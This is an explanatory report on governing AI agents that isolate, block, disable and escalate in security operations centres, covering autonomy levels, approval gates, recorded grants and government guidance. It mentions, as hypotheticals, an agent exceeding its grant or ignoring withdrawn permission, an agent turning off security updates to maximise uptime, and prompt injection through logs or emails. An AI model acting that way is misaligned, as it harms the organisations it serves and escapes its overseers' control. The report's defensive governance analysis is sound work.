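# Governing AI that isolates, blocks, disables and escalates in security operations centres

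## What a security operations centre does, and what its containment actions cost

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, together with its tools, that monitors an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Some organisations staff their own around the clock, and others pay an outside provider. Analysts read alerts, decide which point to a real attack and try to limit the damage. Containment means limiting an attack in progress, before anyone has removed its cause. Usually that involves isolating a computer from the network, blocking a file or traffic to or from an address or domain, or disabling an account so that nobody can sign in with it.

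Software in a security operations centre (SOC) used to raise alarms and leave the response to people. Scripts then took over routine responses, and statistical detectors began to trigger containment directly. AI agents, which are systems that use an AI model to choose steps and carry them out through tools, now investigate cases and can act on what they find. Governing them means deciding which actions they may take without human approval, how much evidence they need, and who is responsible for the result. These decisions depend largely on how much harm each action does when it is wrong. False containment, which is the containment of a machine, address or account that had no part in an attack, can do more harm than the attack it was meant to stop.

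### One case, from sign-in to recovery

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an intruder buys a finance employee's password and uses it at two in the morning. The security company Sophos (2026) traced 67% of the incidents its response teams investigated in the previous year to attacks on identity, such as those that exploit stolen passwords or weak sign-in checks.

The intruder signs in through the company's remote-access gateway, connects to a file server and starts copying files. Each step leaves telemetry, the logs and sensor readings from which a SOC infers what is happening. The sign-in service records the account, time and network address, and the file server logs which files the account opens. The server also runs a sensor program, part of an endpoint detection and response (EDR) tool, which records the programs that start and the connections they make. Vendors often call this sensor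 an agent, but it is unrelated to AI agents. The SOC can also use the sensor to stop a program or disconnect the computer from the network.

All these records go to a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which converts them to a common format and checks them against rules. Most SIEM systems rely heavily on rules and need a good deal of human work, according to *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025). A single record rarely proves an attack, because employees travel and finance staff open many files at the end of a quarter. A rule might therefore raise an alert only when an account signs in from an unfamiliar network and then reads several hundred files within the hour.

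Very little telemetry becomes an alert. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), the security company's hunting service analyses 7 trillion events a day across its customers. Those events produce more than 14 million leads a day, and the leads result in some 36,000 customer notifications a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads. Software makes nearly all the decisions about what deserves attention before a person looks at anything.

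The SOC then investigates whether the sign-in passed a second check, such as a code on the employee's phone, whether the employee has used this network before, and whether the same address tried other accounts. If the evidence suggests an intruder, the SOC disables the account, ends its open sessions and blocks the address. Someone then removes the cause by setting a new password and deleting any phone that the intruder registered for the second check. During recovery, the employee gets the account back, administrators restore altered files from backup, and the SOC watches for the intruder's return.

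### From recommending to executing

The oldest way to automate the containment step is a playbook, a script that runs on a security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform. In this case, the playbook might disable the account and open a ticket if an unfamiliar sign-in coincides with bulk file reading and the account does not belong to a senior executive. People write every branch in advance, so anyone can read the playbook and predict what it will do. It will also disable a travelling employee's account if their activity meets the same conditions. Mohsin and colleagues add that rigid, predefined rules often fail to adapt to new attack patterns.

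A trained detector replaces the hand-written condition with a statistical model that has learned from past attacks and normal activity. The model produces a score, and a fixed response follows when the score crosses the action threshold, which is the probability of a real attack above which a given action is allowed or worthwhile. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption broadly belongs to this family. Nobody can read the model's condition the way they can read a playbook, but the same kind of decision recurs often enough for a SOC to measure the share that was right, which is the detector's precision.

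An AI agent chooses the steps as well as judging the evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from several government agencies, defines agentic AI by its reliance on an AI model to interpret a situation and reason about it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* adds that such systems plan and act towards a goal even when people have defined it loosely, adapt to results, and sometimes create subtasks or further agents. In the finance case, an AI agent might query the sign-in log, then check whether the same address had connected to the payroll system, even if no playbook included that check, and conclude that disabling one account was not enough.

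This freedom makes past performance a weaker guide to what the agent will do. The agent may take different steps the next night on similar evidence, and a SOC cannot test steps it has not thought of. The agent also reads emails, file names and log entries that an intruder may have written. The intruder could hide instructions to the agent in them, which is called prompt injection.

Permissions determine whether any of these systems recommends an action or executes it. An AI agent that writes "disable this account" in a ticket doesn't change the account, but with a credential that can alter accounts, the same agent can lock a person out within seconds. A SOC can put an approval gate between recommendation and execution, where a person must approve an action before it takes effect. The autonomy levels are the degrees of independence on either side of this gate. The Australian Signals Directorate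 draws a similar line, advising human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions".

An AI system with no power to contain anything can still do serious damage by closing a real alert as harmless. Closing an alert changes no system and needs no dangerous permission, but doing so by mistake leaves an intruder free to continue.

### What each action changes, and how to undo it

Blast radius is how much harm a wrong action could do, from one user to the whole organisation. Reversibility is whether the SOC can undo an action before its harm spreads. An action that is easy to undo can still cause harm if the SOC undoes it too late. For example, if the SOC wrongly disables the account of the only person who can release a payment due at noon, restoring the account at one o'clock may take ten seconds, but the payment will already be late.

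To isolate a computer, the SOC sends an order to the computer's EDR sensor, which then blocks all network traffic except, usually, the connection to the security tool. The computer keeps running, so documents stay open and the contents of memory remain available to investigators, who can still query the machine through that connection. Malware also keeps running and can go on encrypting local files. The user loses email, shared drives and everything else that depends on the network, so an office worker whose computer is isolated by mistake can lose most of a working day if nobody acts on the complaint.

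Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes a simple way to undo containment, in which an analyst selects the contained device and clicks to release it. The release normally takes effect within minutes if the machine is switched on and connected, but a technician may have to visit if the sensor has failed. Deciding to release the device takes longer, because Microsoft's procedure has the analyst deal with the risk and finish the investigation first.

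Isolation must also target the right machine. In the finance case, the intruder works from a computer elsewhere, so isolating the employee's laptop achieves nothing. Isolating the file server stops the theft, but it also stops everyone else from working on the server.

Blocking means adding a rule to a firewall, web filter or similar device, or to the EDR sensors when the target is a file. Everything the rule doesn't cover keeps working. The harm from wrongly blocking an address depends on who else uses it: one address at a large hosting company can serve thousands of unrelated websites, and one at a mobile operator can be shared by thousands of customers. Wrongly blocking a common program file can stop that program on every machine in the organisation. Deleting the rule takes seconds, and the change usually reaches all devices within minutes, though stored copies of domain look-ups can extend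 this to hours. People also forget blocks, so a supplier may be unable to connect three months later and not know why. Intruders change addresses easily, so a block delays an attack but seldom ends it.

Disabling an account sets a marker in the organisation's directory that makes new sign-ins fail. The employee can still use anything stored on their computer, but with single sign-on, one disabled account can cut off email, chat, files and payroll together, including the channels they would use to report the mistake. Sessions that are already open may continue. By default, a Windows network issues access tickets that last up to ten hours, so an intruder who already holds one for the file server may keep copying files. Re-enabling the account takes a single click in Microsoft's product, and the change takes minutes to spread through a large directory. If the SOC has also reset the password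 and the second sign-in check, the employee must first prove their identity to a help desk, which can take from half an hour to the next working day.

Session revocation closes part of this gap. It cancels the tokens that keep a user signed in to online services, although some services that have already accepted a token will honour it for another hour or so. The SOC cannot undo a revocation, but the disruption is small because a legitimate user can sign in again in about a minute. An intruder who still has the password can do the same, so the SOC also needs to change the password or disable the account.

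Killing a process, which means stopping a running program, has more serious irreversible effects. It works at once and leaves the rest of the computer alone, but whatever the program held in memory is lost, including any unsaved work or evidence of the attack. A word processor restarts in seconds, but a large database stopped in the middle of its work may need much longer to repair itself. Malware often installs a second mechanism that restarts it, so the kill may not last.

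Purging mail removes a message from every mailbox that received it, without affecting other mail. Administrators can restore a soft-deleted message for a limited period, often about two weeks, but may be unable to restore a hard-deleted one. Mistaken purges can go unreported because, unlike an employee with an isolated laptop, who complains within minutes, an employee whose genuine invoice or court notice was purged does not know it is missing.

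Escalating means passing a case or a decision to a person or to someone with more authority. It takes up time and attention while the intruder remains active, though it can look like the safe choice when the evidence is mixed because it leaves every system running. Mohsin and colleagues repeat an older survey finding that SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. At ten minutes each, a day's alerts would fill 93 eight-hour shifts. The survey is dated and the averages hide great differences between organisations, but even a tenth of that volume would fill about nine shifts. A system that escalates every doubtful case therefore replaces the risk of a wrong action with the risk that nobody reads the message. AI agents are also adding to the load. In CrowdStrike's data, detection leads triggered by AI agents are growing at 2.5 times the rate of those triggered by people.

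### The same action on different targets

Isolating a laptop affects one person, who can often borrow another one. The EDR sensor is already in place, the owner notices at once, and releasing the laptop takes minutes. This makes laptop isolation among the least harmful actions to get wrong if a SOC wants to let software act first and review afterwards.

A domain controller is the directory server that checks passwords and issues access tickets for a Windows network. If the software isolates the only one, sign-ins begin to fail across the organisation, and running services follow as their tickets expire. A company with several controllers can carry on with the others, unless the same faulty evidence leads the software to isolate them all. Analysts who sign in to their security tools through that directory may also be unable to reverse the isolation. Wrongly isolating a machine does the most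 harm here, but so does failing to act, because this is the machine intruders most want. Sophos's figures, as reproduced in KBI.Media's *Sophos Active Adversary Report Finds Identity Attacks Dominate as Threat Groups Proliferate*, put the time from entry to the directory server at 3.4 hours.

A shared service account is used by programs, rather than a person, to sign in to one another. A backup job, a website and a payroll run may all depend on the same account. If an analyst disables it, some of them fail immediately, while others fail at their next scheduled run, perhaps at the end of the month, so the error can surface long after the analyst has closed the case. Re-enabling the account is quick. But if the SOC has changed the password, somebody must enter the new one everywhere a program stores it, and many organisations have no complete list of those places.

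Hospital and factory devices often cannot run an EDR sensor, so the SOC isolates them from outside, at a network switch or firewall. The infusion pump or machine controller keeps running, but it may lose its connection to the nurses' station that receives a patient's readings, or to the screen an operator uses to supervise a furnace. Restoring the connection takes seconds but does not undo a missed alarm or a spoiled batch, and some equipment needs an engineer to check it before it restarts. The command sent to the switch is the same for an infusion pump as for a meeting-room television, and an AI agent can tell the two apart only if somebody has recorded what each device does.

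### How fast intruders move

Delaying containment also gives an intruder more time to spread and steal data. CrowdStrike (2026) tracks breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first access and the move to another system. Among criminal groups it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, 65% faster than in 2024, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data began to leave within four minutes of entry. An intruder with a stolen password may not need to move to another system at all. The criminal group that CrowdStrike calls SNARKY SPIDER takes over single sign-on accounts by deceiving people over the telephone, and in one incident it went from takeover to data theft in under five minutes without moving between machines.

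Attackers also favour times outside business hours, when 88% of ransomware deployments and 79% of data thefts took place, according to Sophos figures reported by KBI.Media. An approval gate that works well during the day may have nobody available to approve actions at night.

Other figures need more careful interpretation. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) gives 72 minutes from entry to data theft, down from 285 a year earlier, but only for the fastest quarter of intrusions. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the annual review by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reports that the median time between one criminal group's break-in and the hand-over to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in.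 Such hand-overs appeared in 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Nobody could approve a containment action within 22 seconds, and much automatic containment would also be too slow. Kutscher advises treating routine malware alerts as urgent and cleaning up before a human intruder starts work.

Other figures in the same review suggest that speed matters less in some intrusions. Median dwell time, the time an intruder spends inside before being detected, rose from 11 days to 14, and reached 122 days in espionage cases and those involving North Korean IT workers. Sophos's own median, however, fell to three days, partly because defenders reacted faster. When an intruder has been inside for weeks, a ten-minute wait for approval makes little difference, and hastily isolating one machine may warn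 an intruder who controls five others. With ransomware, delay can do harm as irreversible as any wrong containment. Kutscher found groups deliberately attacking backups and the systems that manage virtual machines, so that victims would have to either pay or rebuild.

All four companies sell incident response, and their figures come from customers and from cases serious enough to investigate. The figures support the claim that some attacks move faster than a person can decide how to respond, but they cannot show what share of all attacks do so.

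AI has made fast attacks easier to carry out. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI-driven hacking frameworks, according to Johnson's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). A CrowdStrike analyst described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the intruder gave an AI agent little more than a target. Ninety minutes later, the agent had found and exploited a flaw in the way a system handled database queries. In another attack, known as JadePuffer, an AI agent rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds and carried on, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). The same operation may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and it encrypted the data in a way that left the victim unable to recover it.

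MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) disputes that any of this calls for AI in defence. The ransomware WannaCry spread between computers and networks without human direction or AI, and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million machines. The objection is sound but limited. Attacks faster than people are an old problem, and attackers' use of AI does not by itself justify giving an AI agent the power to disable accounts, since a playbook can also act in seconds. The NCSC's evidence tends to support the objection. None of the weaknesses the NCSC saw attackers use was new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the frameworks are noisy enough for defenders to detect easily, at least until somebody builds a stealthier one.

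David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. His *One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC, 2026) starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems and defenders political ones. An attacker whose AI agent crashes the wrong server loses a few minutes, but a defender whose agent isolates the wrong server interrupts a colleague's service and will be asked who allowed it.

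## Who may decide: autonomy levels and recorded grants

An AI agent's authority is the set of actions it may take, and its autonomy is how independently it may take them. In the finance case, an agent whose credential can disable accounts has the authority to lock the employee out. If an analyst must approve each lockout, the agent has little autonomy in using that authority, though it may search the sign-in logs without approval. A team that confuses authority with autonomy may require approval for harmless log searches, or leave a powerful credential with an agent that everyone thinks of as an adviser.

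A decision right is the recognised authority to take or approve a given kind of action. People hold decision rights and can use them to give an AI agent a grant. A grant is a recorded permission to take one kind of action at a stated level of autonomy and within stated limits. One named role, the accountable person, answers for what the agent does under the grant and may renew, widen or withdraw it.

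### The people who hold decision rights

In the finance case, the night analyst sees the unfamiliar sign-in first and may have the right to disable an ordinary employee's account. The SOC manager decides which actions analysts may take alone. If the intrusion spreads, an incident lead takes over and coordinates the response. The owner of the file server knows what stops when the server goes offline and usually expects a say first. The security chief sets the policy and accepts the remaining risk. An outside provider may hold some of these rights by contract.

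Analysts' rights also differ with seniority. Mohsin and colleagues divide SOC staff into four tiers. Tier 1 analysts watch alerts and escalate cases, Tier 2 analysts handle containment, Tier 3 analysts hunt for hidden intruders and tune the detectors, and Tier 4 staff handle policy and the largest decisions, such as those in a ransomware outbreak. Under this scheme, a Tier 1 analyst alone on the night shift who recognised the theft would have to wake somebody to stop it.

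Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, in *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, help explain why so many people end up with the rights. They sorted 29 SOC functions by the thinking, attention and coordination each one demands. Carrying out a containment command is easy, and one analyst can do it alone. Choosing the command requires several SOC staff to work slowly and carefully, and estimating its effect on the organisation requires people from outside the SOC, who know the business but not the attack. If they are right, software can most easily take over carrying out the command, which is not the hard part of the decision. Their sorting rests on expert judgement, and they had not yet built or tested the agents they propose.

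An organisation can use a response authority matrix to record who may make which decisions during an incident. Plurilock's *What is a Response Authority Matrix?* describes assigning these decisions by severity. The SOC handles a few suspicious sign-in attempts, and executives are brought in when ransomware spreads through production systems. But severity is an incomplete guide, because an analyst can do great harm in a minor incident by isolating the wrong server. Cyber Security News recommends sorting by action instead, so that revoking a suspicious session does not need the same approval as shutting down a customer-facing system. Sorting by action also suits AI agents better, because the harm from a mistaken action depends on what it breaks, regardless of how serious the alert looked.

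### How a provider's contract sets its right to act

Companies that buy managed detection and response (MDR) have an outside SOC watch their systems, which gives some decision rights to people they do not employ. Sophos offers its MDR customers three response modes. In Authorize mode, Sophos takes any action needed to resolve the threat and notifies the customer. In Collaborate mode, it works with the customer's contacts. In Notify Only mode, it can investigate to a limited extent and send notifications, but cannot act against the threat. Sophos' *MDR setup* strongly recommends Authorize or Collaborate and advises against using Notify Only for long. The customer must name at least one authorised contact before using the service.

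Collaborate mode requires written authorisation before Sophos acts. However, the customer can tick an optional checkbox that lets Sophos proceed as it would in Authorize mode if it tries to phone the listed contacts and none of them responds. A customer who forgets about the checkbox may wrongly believe that it approves every action, and may not discover the mistake until after an attack.

These modes set the provider's autonomy, but its authority, meaning the actions Sophos can take, depends on which products the customer has deployed and connected. When Sophos added response actions for Microsoft 365, it told its partners that once a customer in Authorize mode had enabled the integration, Sophos analysts would carry out those actions immediately when needed. A customer who chose Authorize mode when the service covered only laptops can therefore extend Sophos's authority to email and online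 accounts without reconsidering the mode.

Under *Managed Detection and Response and Managed Detection and Response Plus*, Sophos' contractual service description in force in September 2026, Sophos decides whether a case is of high or critical severity, and its classification is final. The description also defines response actions to include more than what an analyst does by hand. A customer who picks Authorize mode expecting human analysts to do the work should therefore ask how much of it software may do.

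Other providers set the limits differently. ThreatDown lets a customer authorise isolation of any computer, of any computer outside named groups such as critical servers, or of none. A new customer has no groups yet, so at first it can only allow isolation everywhere or nowhere. Kaseya's *Configuring SOC settings* describes similar controls over the types of action its SOC may take. Only one administrator role can change these settings, which matters because anyone who can edit them can in effect grant decision rights.

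### Five levels and a formula

Mohsin and colleagues (2025) adapted their autonomy levels from SAE International's scale for self-driving cars. They also give each level a range on an autonomy scale, A, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Level | Range of A | Division of work | In the finance case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | about 0 | People do everything | An analyst finds the sign-in in the logs and disables the account |
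| 1, AI-assisted | 0.2–0.4 | AI ranks alerts and recommends | An analyst reads the advice and disables the account |
| 2, semi-autonomous | 0.4–0.6 | AI acts after approval | An analyst approves, and the AI system disables the account |
| 3, conditionally autonomous | 0.7–0.8 | AI carries out defined tasks, and people handle exceptions | The AI system disables the account unless something about the case is unusual |
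| 4, fully autonomous | 0.9–1.0 | AI handles the whole response, and people audit it | The AI system disables the account, manages the recovery and writes the report |

The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is less clear than the table suggests. In the paper's example of level 2, software starts isolating infected computers automatically and waits for confirmation only when the target is a critical server or a privileged account. It therefore isolates an ordinary laptop without confirmation, which is close to level 3.

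To choose a level for a task, the authors propose a formula:

A = 1 − (λ1·C + λ2·R)(1 − T)

C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is the analysts' trust in the system, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights λ1 and λ2, also between 0 and 1, set how much complexity and risk count. Human involvement is H = 1 − A.

Suppose a SOC is deciding how independently an agent should isolate an important server. It weights complexity and risk at 0.5 each and judges the task moderately complex (C = 0.5) and very risky (R = 0.9), but it trusts the agent (T = 0.8). The weighted sum of complexity and risk is 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70. Multiplying this by 1 − T, or 0.2, gives 0.14, and subtracting that from 1 gives A = 0.86. This falls between level 3, which ends at 0.8, and level 4, which begins at 0.9, so the formula doesn't determine whether people should handle exceptions or only audit afterwards.

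A more serious problem is that trust can cancel risk. If T = 1, the term (1 − T) is zero and A = 1 for every task, whether the agent is isolating a meeting-room laptop or the only domain controller. T may never reach 1 in practice, but high trust has nearly the same effect. At T = 0.8, lowering the risk from 0.9 to 0.1 raises A only from 0.86 to 0.94. Trust would have to fall to about 0.43 before the formula put the important server at level 2, where a person approves the action. A SOC that wanted approval for such a server regardless of the agent's record would have to add a separate rule.

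Trust has its own formula, T = α1·E + α2·P + α3·(1 − U), where E is how well the system explains itself, P is its past performance, U is its uncertainty, and the weights add up to 1. Because the terms are added, a strong score on one can make up for a weak score on another. With equal weights, a system with a poor record (P = 0.4) still reaches T = 0.8 if it explains itself perfectly and shows no uncertainty, so a fluent, overconfident agent would score well.

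Another problem is that the weights λ1 and λ2 need not add up to 1. If a SOC sets both at 1, the important server's score falls from 0.86 to 0.72, which is level 3, and a complex, risky task with little trust can score below zero. Governance is outside the paper's scope, so the framework also leaves open who chooses the weights. The formula is most useful as a list of things to consider, and differences in the second decimal place of a score mean very little.

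A case study illustrates the framework in a simulated seaport of 55 virtual machines, where teams of four attackers and ten defenders faced each other in a series of exercises. The attackers targeted depth sensors in the shipping channel, a conveyor belt for iron ore and an autonomous train. The defenders worked with CyberAlly, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT models, which needed approval for major actions and so operated mainly at level 2. The share of false positives among alerts fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes.

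These results support using an AI assistant under supervision, at least in a simulation and with defenders who had time to get used to it. They do not validate the formula, because the paper gives no values for C, R, T or the weights and does not compare the same attacks at different autonomy levels. The analysts also reversed some blocks that the assistant had made unintentionally, but the paper does not give a count of these, so the case study cannot show how often the assistant contained something it should have left alone.

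### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Security specialist Lenny Zeltser proposes a written record instead of a formula. His Security Autonomy Matrix (2026), which he summarises for the training organisation SANS, is a table with one row for each security workflow where an AI system's mistakes could be serious or hard to reverse. Its levels closely match those of Mohsin and colleagues. At L0 (Manual) a person does all the work, at L1 (Advisory) the AI system recommends actions, and at L2 (Supervised) it acts once a person approves. At L3 (Conditional) it acts within set limits while people handle exceptions, and at L4 (Independent) people audit its actions afterwards. Authority grows most between L2 and L3, because L3 is the first level where the system can act without a person approving each action.

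Zeltser assigns these levels to five classes of action. A read queries data, so a mistaken one changes nothing but may expose private information. A write changes a system in a way the agent can reverse. A send is a message to someone outside the team, which nobody can take back. A spend commits money or computing credits. A delete removes something the agent cannot restore by itself. An agent that cleans up phishing emails might read mailboxes at L4 but delete emails at L2, with a person approving each deletion.

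The team lists every change an action makes. The action is a write if the agent could undo all of them in the same system, with the authority it already has and without a saved copy. Otherwise, it is a delete. Isolating a computer is a write because the agent can reconnect it through the same security tool. Disabling an account is also a write. Killing a process is a delete because restarting the program doesn't restore what it held in memory. Quarantining a file is a delete too, since the file can be restored only from a stored copy. Having a backup makes a mistake easier to recover from, but it doesn't turn a delete into a write, because the change is permanent if the backup fails.

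How an action is classed can depend on the product. ThreatDown requires a reboot to lift isolation, and a reboot clears the computer's memory, so a strict reader might class ThreatDown's isolation as a delete.

The class is also a poor measure of harm. By the same test, revoking a session is a delete but disrupts very little, while isolating the only domain controller is a write but can stop a whole company from working. Zeltser allows for this by having the team weigh blast radius and reversibility separately when deciding where a person must approve. The same class of action can then have a high autonomy level in one workflow and a low one in another.

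### The sample row for isolating computers

Each row holds the workflow's name and five decisions. The sample row for isolating an endpoint (a laptop, server or similar machine) is shortened below.

| Column | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Endpoint isolation, which begins with a detection |
| Autonomy by action class | Read at L4; write, meaning isolation, at L2 |
| Accountable person | SOC manager, with an on-call incident lead after hours |
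| Gate | An analyst approves each isolation; the incident lead approves any server or more than five workstations |
| Residual risk and safeguard | The agent could isolate a machine the business needs; the incident lead therefore gets a page about each isolation, and help-desk staff can undo a mistaken one within minutes |
| Triggers and expiry | Two false isolations in a quarter keep the write grant at L2 or return it there; an accurate quarter is grounds for L3; the default expiry date applies |

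Zeltser made these values up, including the limit of five workstations and the two false isolations, to show how a row works. An organisation with 50 computers would need different figures from one with 50,000.

Under this row, an agent that finds malware on three laptops can investigate by itself but must wait for an analyst before isolating them. If it finds malware on seven laptops or one server, the incident lead must approve the isolation. If the accountable person later raised the grant to L3, the agent could immediately isolate up to five workstations in an incident if the detection was high-confidence. It would still need the incident lead's approval to isolate a sixth workstation or any server.

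The row would help very little in the finance case, where the SOC needs to disable an account instead. Disabling accounts needs a separate row with its own limits, which might exclude service accounts and the accounts of SOC staff.

The limit of five applies to each incident, so if a faulty detection rule opened 40 incidents in an hour, an agent at L3 could isolate 200 workstations without exceeding its grant. An hourly limit across all incidents would prevent this. The limit also treats all workstations alike, although five laptops in a sales office are easier to spare than five computers at a nurses' station. A SOC can handle this by listing machines to exclude, as ThreatDown's customers do.

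The column for the accountable person records who answers for the grant, which is a separate duty from approving each action. An analyst who approves an isolation answers for that one decision, while the SOC manager answers for letting the agent propose isolations at all and for whether it should still be allowed to. Attaching the manager's duty to a role as well as to a named person means it passes to a successor when the manager leaves. The sample row does not mention the system owner, so an organisation that wants a server's owner to approve its isolation must write that into the gate.

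A row also has no effect on the agent until somebody turns it into permissions. If the agent's credential can isolate any machine at any time, recording its level as L2 does not restrict it. Many security tools cannot hold one class of action for approval while letting another run freely. Where a tool cannot do this, Zeltser recommends adding a manual check or lowering the grant to a level the team can enforce. An agent that works in several workflows needs a separate identity for each, because a shared identity would let it use the most permissive row's permissions in all of them.

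### One level per system or one per action

A single autonomy level for a whole system is easy to explain and check. Security Boulevard's *Agentic AI in the SOC* (2026) recommends three steps: the system first suggests actions, then gathers evidence and prepares changes, and finally carries out limited, reversible actions under policy. A security chief can tell colleagues which step the SOC has reached. Sophos's response modes are similarly simple, since a customer under attack has only one word to remember.

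Setting one autonomy level for a whole system makes it either slower or less safe. If a SOC chooses L2, people must approve thousands of harmless log searches. If it chooses L4 to avoid this, the agent is also allowed to purge mail and kill processes unsupervised. Yaich and colleagues add that suitable autonomy varies between SOC functions and between phases of one task. Intrusion prevention systems already isolate computers automatically under predefined conditions, but few organisations would let the same software judge what an outage will cost the business.

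Setting a level for each action avoids this problem but creates more work, because someone must write the grants, enforce them and keep them current. Zeltser reduces the work by leaving out workflows in which mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. Naming only the action is seldom specific enough, so a useful grant also states which targets it covers and how many.

Rob Fuller's Standing Authority Matrix is a simpler table of small, easily reversed actions, each listed with the person who approved it in advance and the documented way to undo it. Listed actions run at machine speed, and any other action waits for a person. Fuller and Zeltser independently arrived at the idea of approving actions in advance within recorded limits.

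Fuller's design suits a SOC that wants a quick, unambiguous answer during an attack. It has no intermediate levels, so it cannot record that an agent may prepare an action or carry it out after approval. It also doesn't help when an action is urgent but hard to undo, such as shutting down a server that ransomware is encrypting, because a person must still decide, however fast the attack moves. A SOC can combine the two designs by using Fuller's list as the part of Zeltser's matrix that has reached L3.

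### How much autonomy to allow

The case for wider autonomy rests mainly on speed. *The Speed Problem*, by the technology integrator WWT, argues that every approval step takes time that an attacker with AI agents does not need. It also finds that most products sold as autonomous SOCs only investigate and leave the containment decision to a person. Ontinue's *When Attacks Move in Seconds* proposes authorising in-house teams, outside SOCs and automated systems in advance to take urgent actions. Ontinue sells such services, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. People who assign this authority before an attack have longer to think about it, and nobody has to reach them at night for approval.

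The financial evidence is weaker. Badlani's *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One* cites IBM's finding that organisations that made extensive use of AI and automation saved about $1.9 million per breach and resolved breaches roughly 80 days sooner. These organisations may also have had larger budgets and better staff. The finding covers AI and automation in general, so it does not show that removing human approval produced the savings.

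One reason to keep people in charge is that speed may rarely be decisive. MalwareTech argues that "machine speed" describes only a very small subset of attacks. If so, a SOC that removes its approval gates everywhere risks false containment in every case but benefits in only a few. It could instead remove them only for the fastest attacks, such as ransomware that has begun to encrypt files. Yaich and colleagues argue that people remain irreplaceable in critical or ambiguous incidents because they can interpret uncertainty, reconcile conflicting information and weigh trade-offs. This seems right for the file server in the finance case, where the harm from isolation depends on whether it is the last day of the quarter, which the logs may not show.

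Adding a person does not guarantee a better decision. Yaich and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone, and the losses were in decision tasks. The studies came from many fields, so the result may not carry over to containment. But it suggests that an analyst who approves isolations all night may add delay without improving accuracy much. Requiring approval is most valuable when the approver has information the agent lacks, such as what a server is for, and has time to use it.

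On this reasoning, an agent could isolate a few ordinary workstations on strong evidence without approval, because the approving analyst seldom knows more than the agent does, and the help desk can quickly reverse a mistake. Before isolating a shared server, the agent should get approval from someone who knows what depends on it. If waiting could be ruinous, as when an intruder is about to take over a domain controller, the system owner and the security chief can agree in advance on when the SOC may isolate it without calling them.

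## What government guidance and law require

Organisations can legally depart from government guidance on AI agents. The guidance allows for automatic containment when the action is small, approved in advance and easy to undo. European Union (EU) law is binding, but little of it deals directly with containment. The EU's AI Act keeps most security tools out of its high-risk category, while EU data protection law can limit how an employer locks a worker out of an account.

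### Five kinds of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. The guidance covers AI agents in any job and sorts their risks into five categories.

Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its task needs, because an intruder who takes over the agent gains the same access. Design and configuration risks come from weak set-up. For example, an agent that checks its permissions only when it starts could go on isolating servers after the SOC manager had withdrawn its permission to do so. Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. For example, an agent told to maximise uptime might turn off security updates because they require reboots.

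Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data, which can lead one agent to rely on another's mistaken output. Accountability risks arise when nobody can trace an action to its cause. If one agent scores a sign-in, a second chooses the response and a third disables the account, the accountable person may struggle to work out which step went wrong.

### High-impact actions and safe failure

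The agencies advise organisations to stop agents from taking high-impact actions without prior human approval. They do not define "high impact", but their examples of actions that warrant a checkpoint are system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records. Isolating, blocking and disabling are not on the list, so each organisation has to classify them by likely impact and reversibility.

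The agencies say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, an agent could classify isolating a file server as minor, by mistake or because an intruder had hidden instructions in a log entry.

The agencies suggest that several AI agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. A second agent can respond in seconds, which helps during a fast attack. But if both agents use the same model and read the same misleading logs, they may well make the same mistake.

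When an agent is uncertain, it should by default stop and escalate to a person. This is safe for an agent that processes invoices, but in a SOC the intruder carries on while the agent waits. The agencies also recommend that an agent keep partly working when one function fails, so an agent that has stopped isolating computers could still collect evidence for the analyst.

Under the guidance, operators should be able to return an agent to an earlier version that behaved well and to reverse the actions it took. A SOC needs both, because restoring an earlier version of an agent does not reconnect the laptops it has already isolated.

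The agencies conclude that organisations should prioritise resilience and reversibility over efficiency, and use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out much of a SOC's work, since even sign-in logs contain sensitive information.

### Whether the advice permits automatic containment

*Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, the Australian Signals Directorate's paper for security leaders, comes closer to permitting automatic containment. It advises limiting autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". AI may run several response playbooks at once, at machine speed, while people oversee high-impact decisions. In uncertain cases, AI should propose containment and leave the decision to a human responder.

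Under these conditions, an agent in the finance case could disable the employee's account at two in the morning if the evidence was clear and the SOC had approved that action in advance for ordinary accounts. Isolating the file server, a high-impact action, would still need a person.

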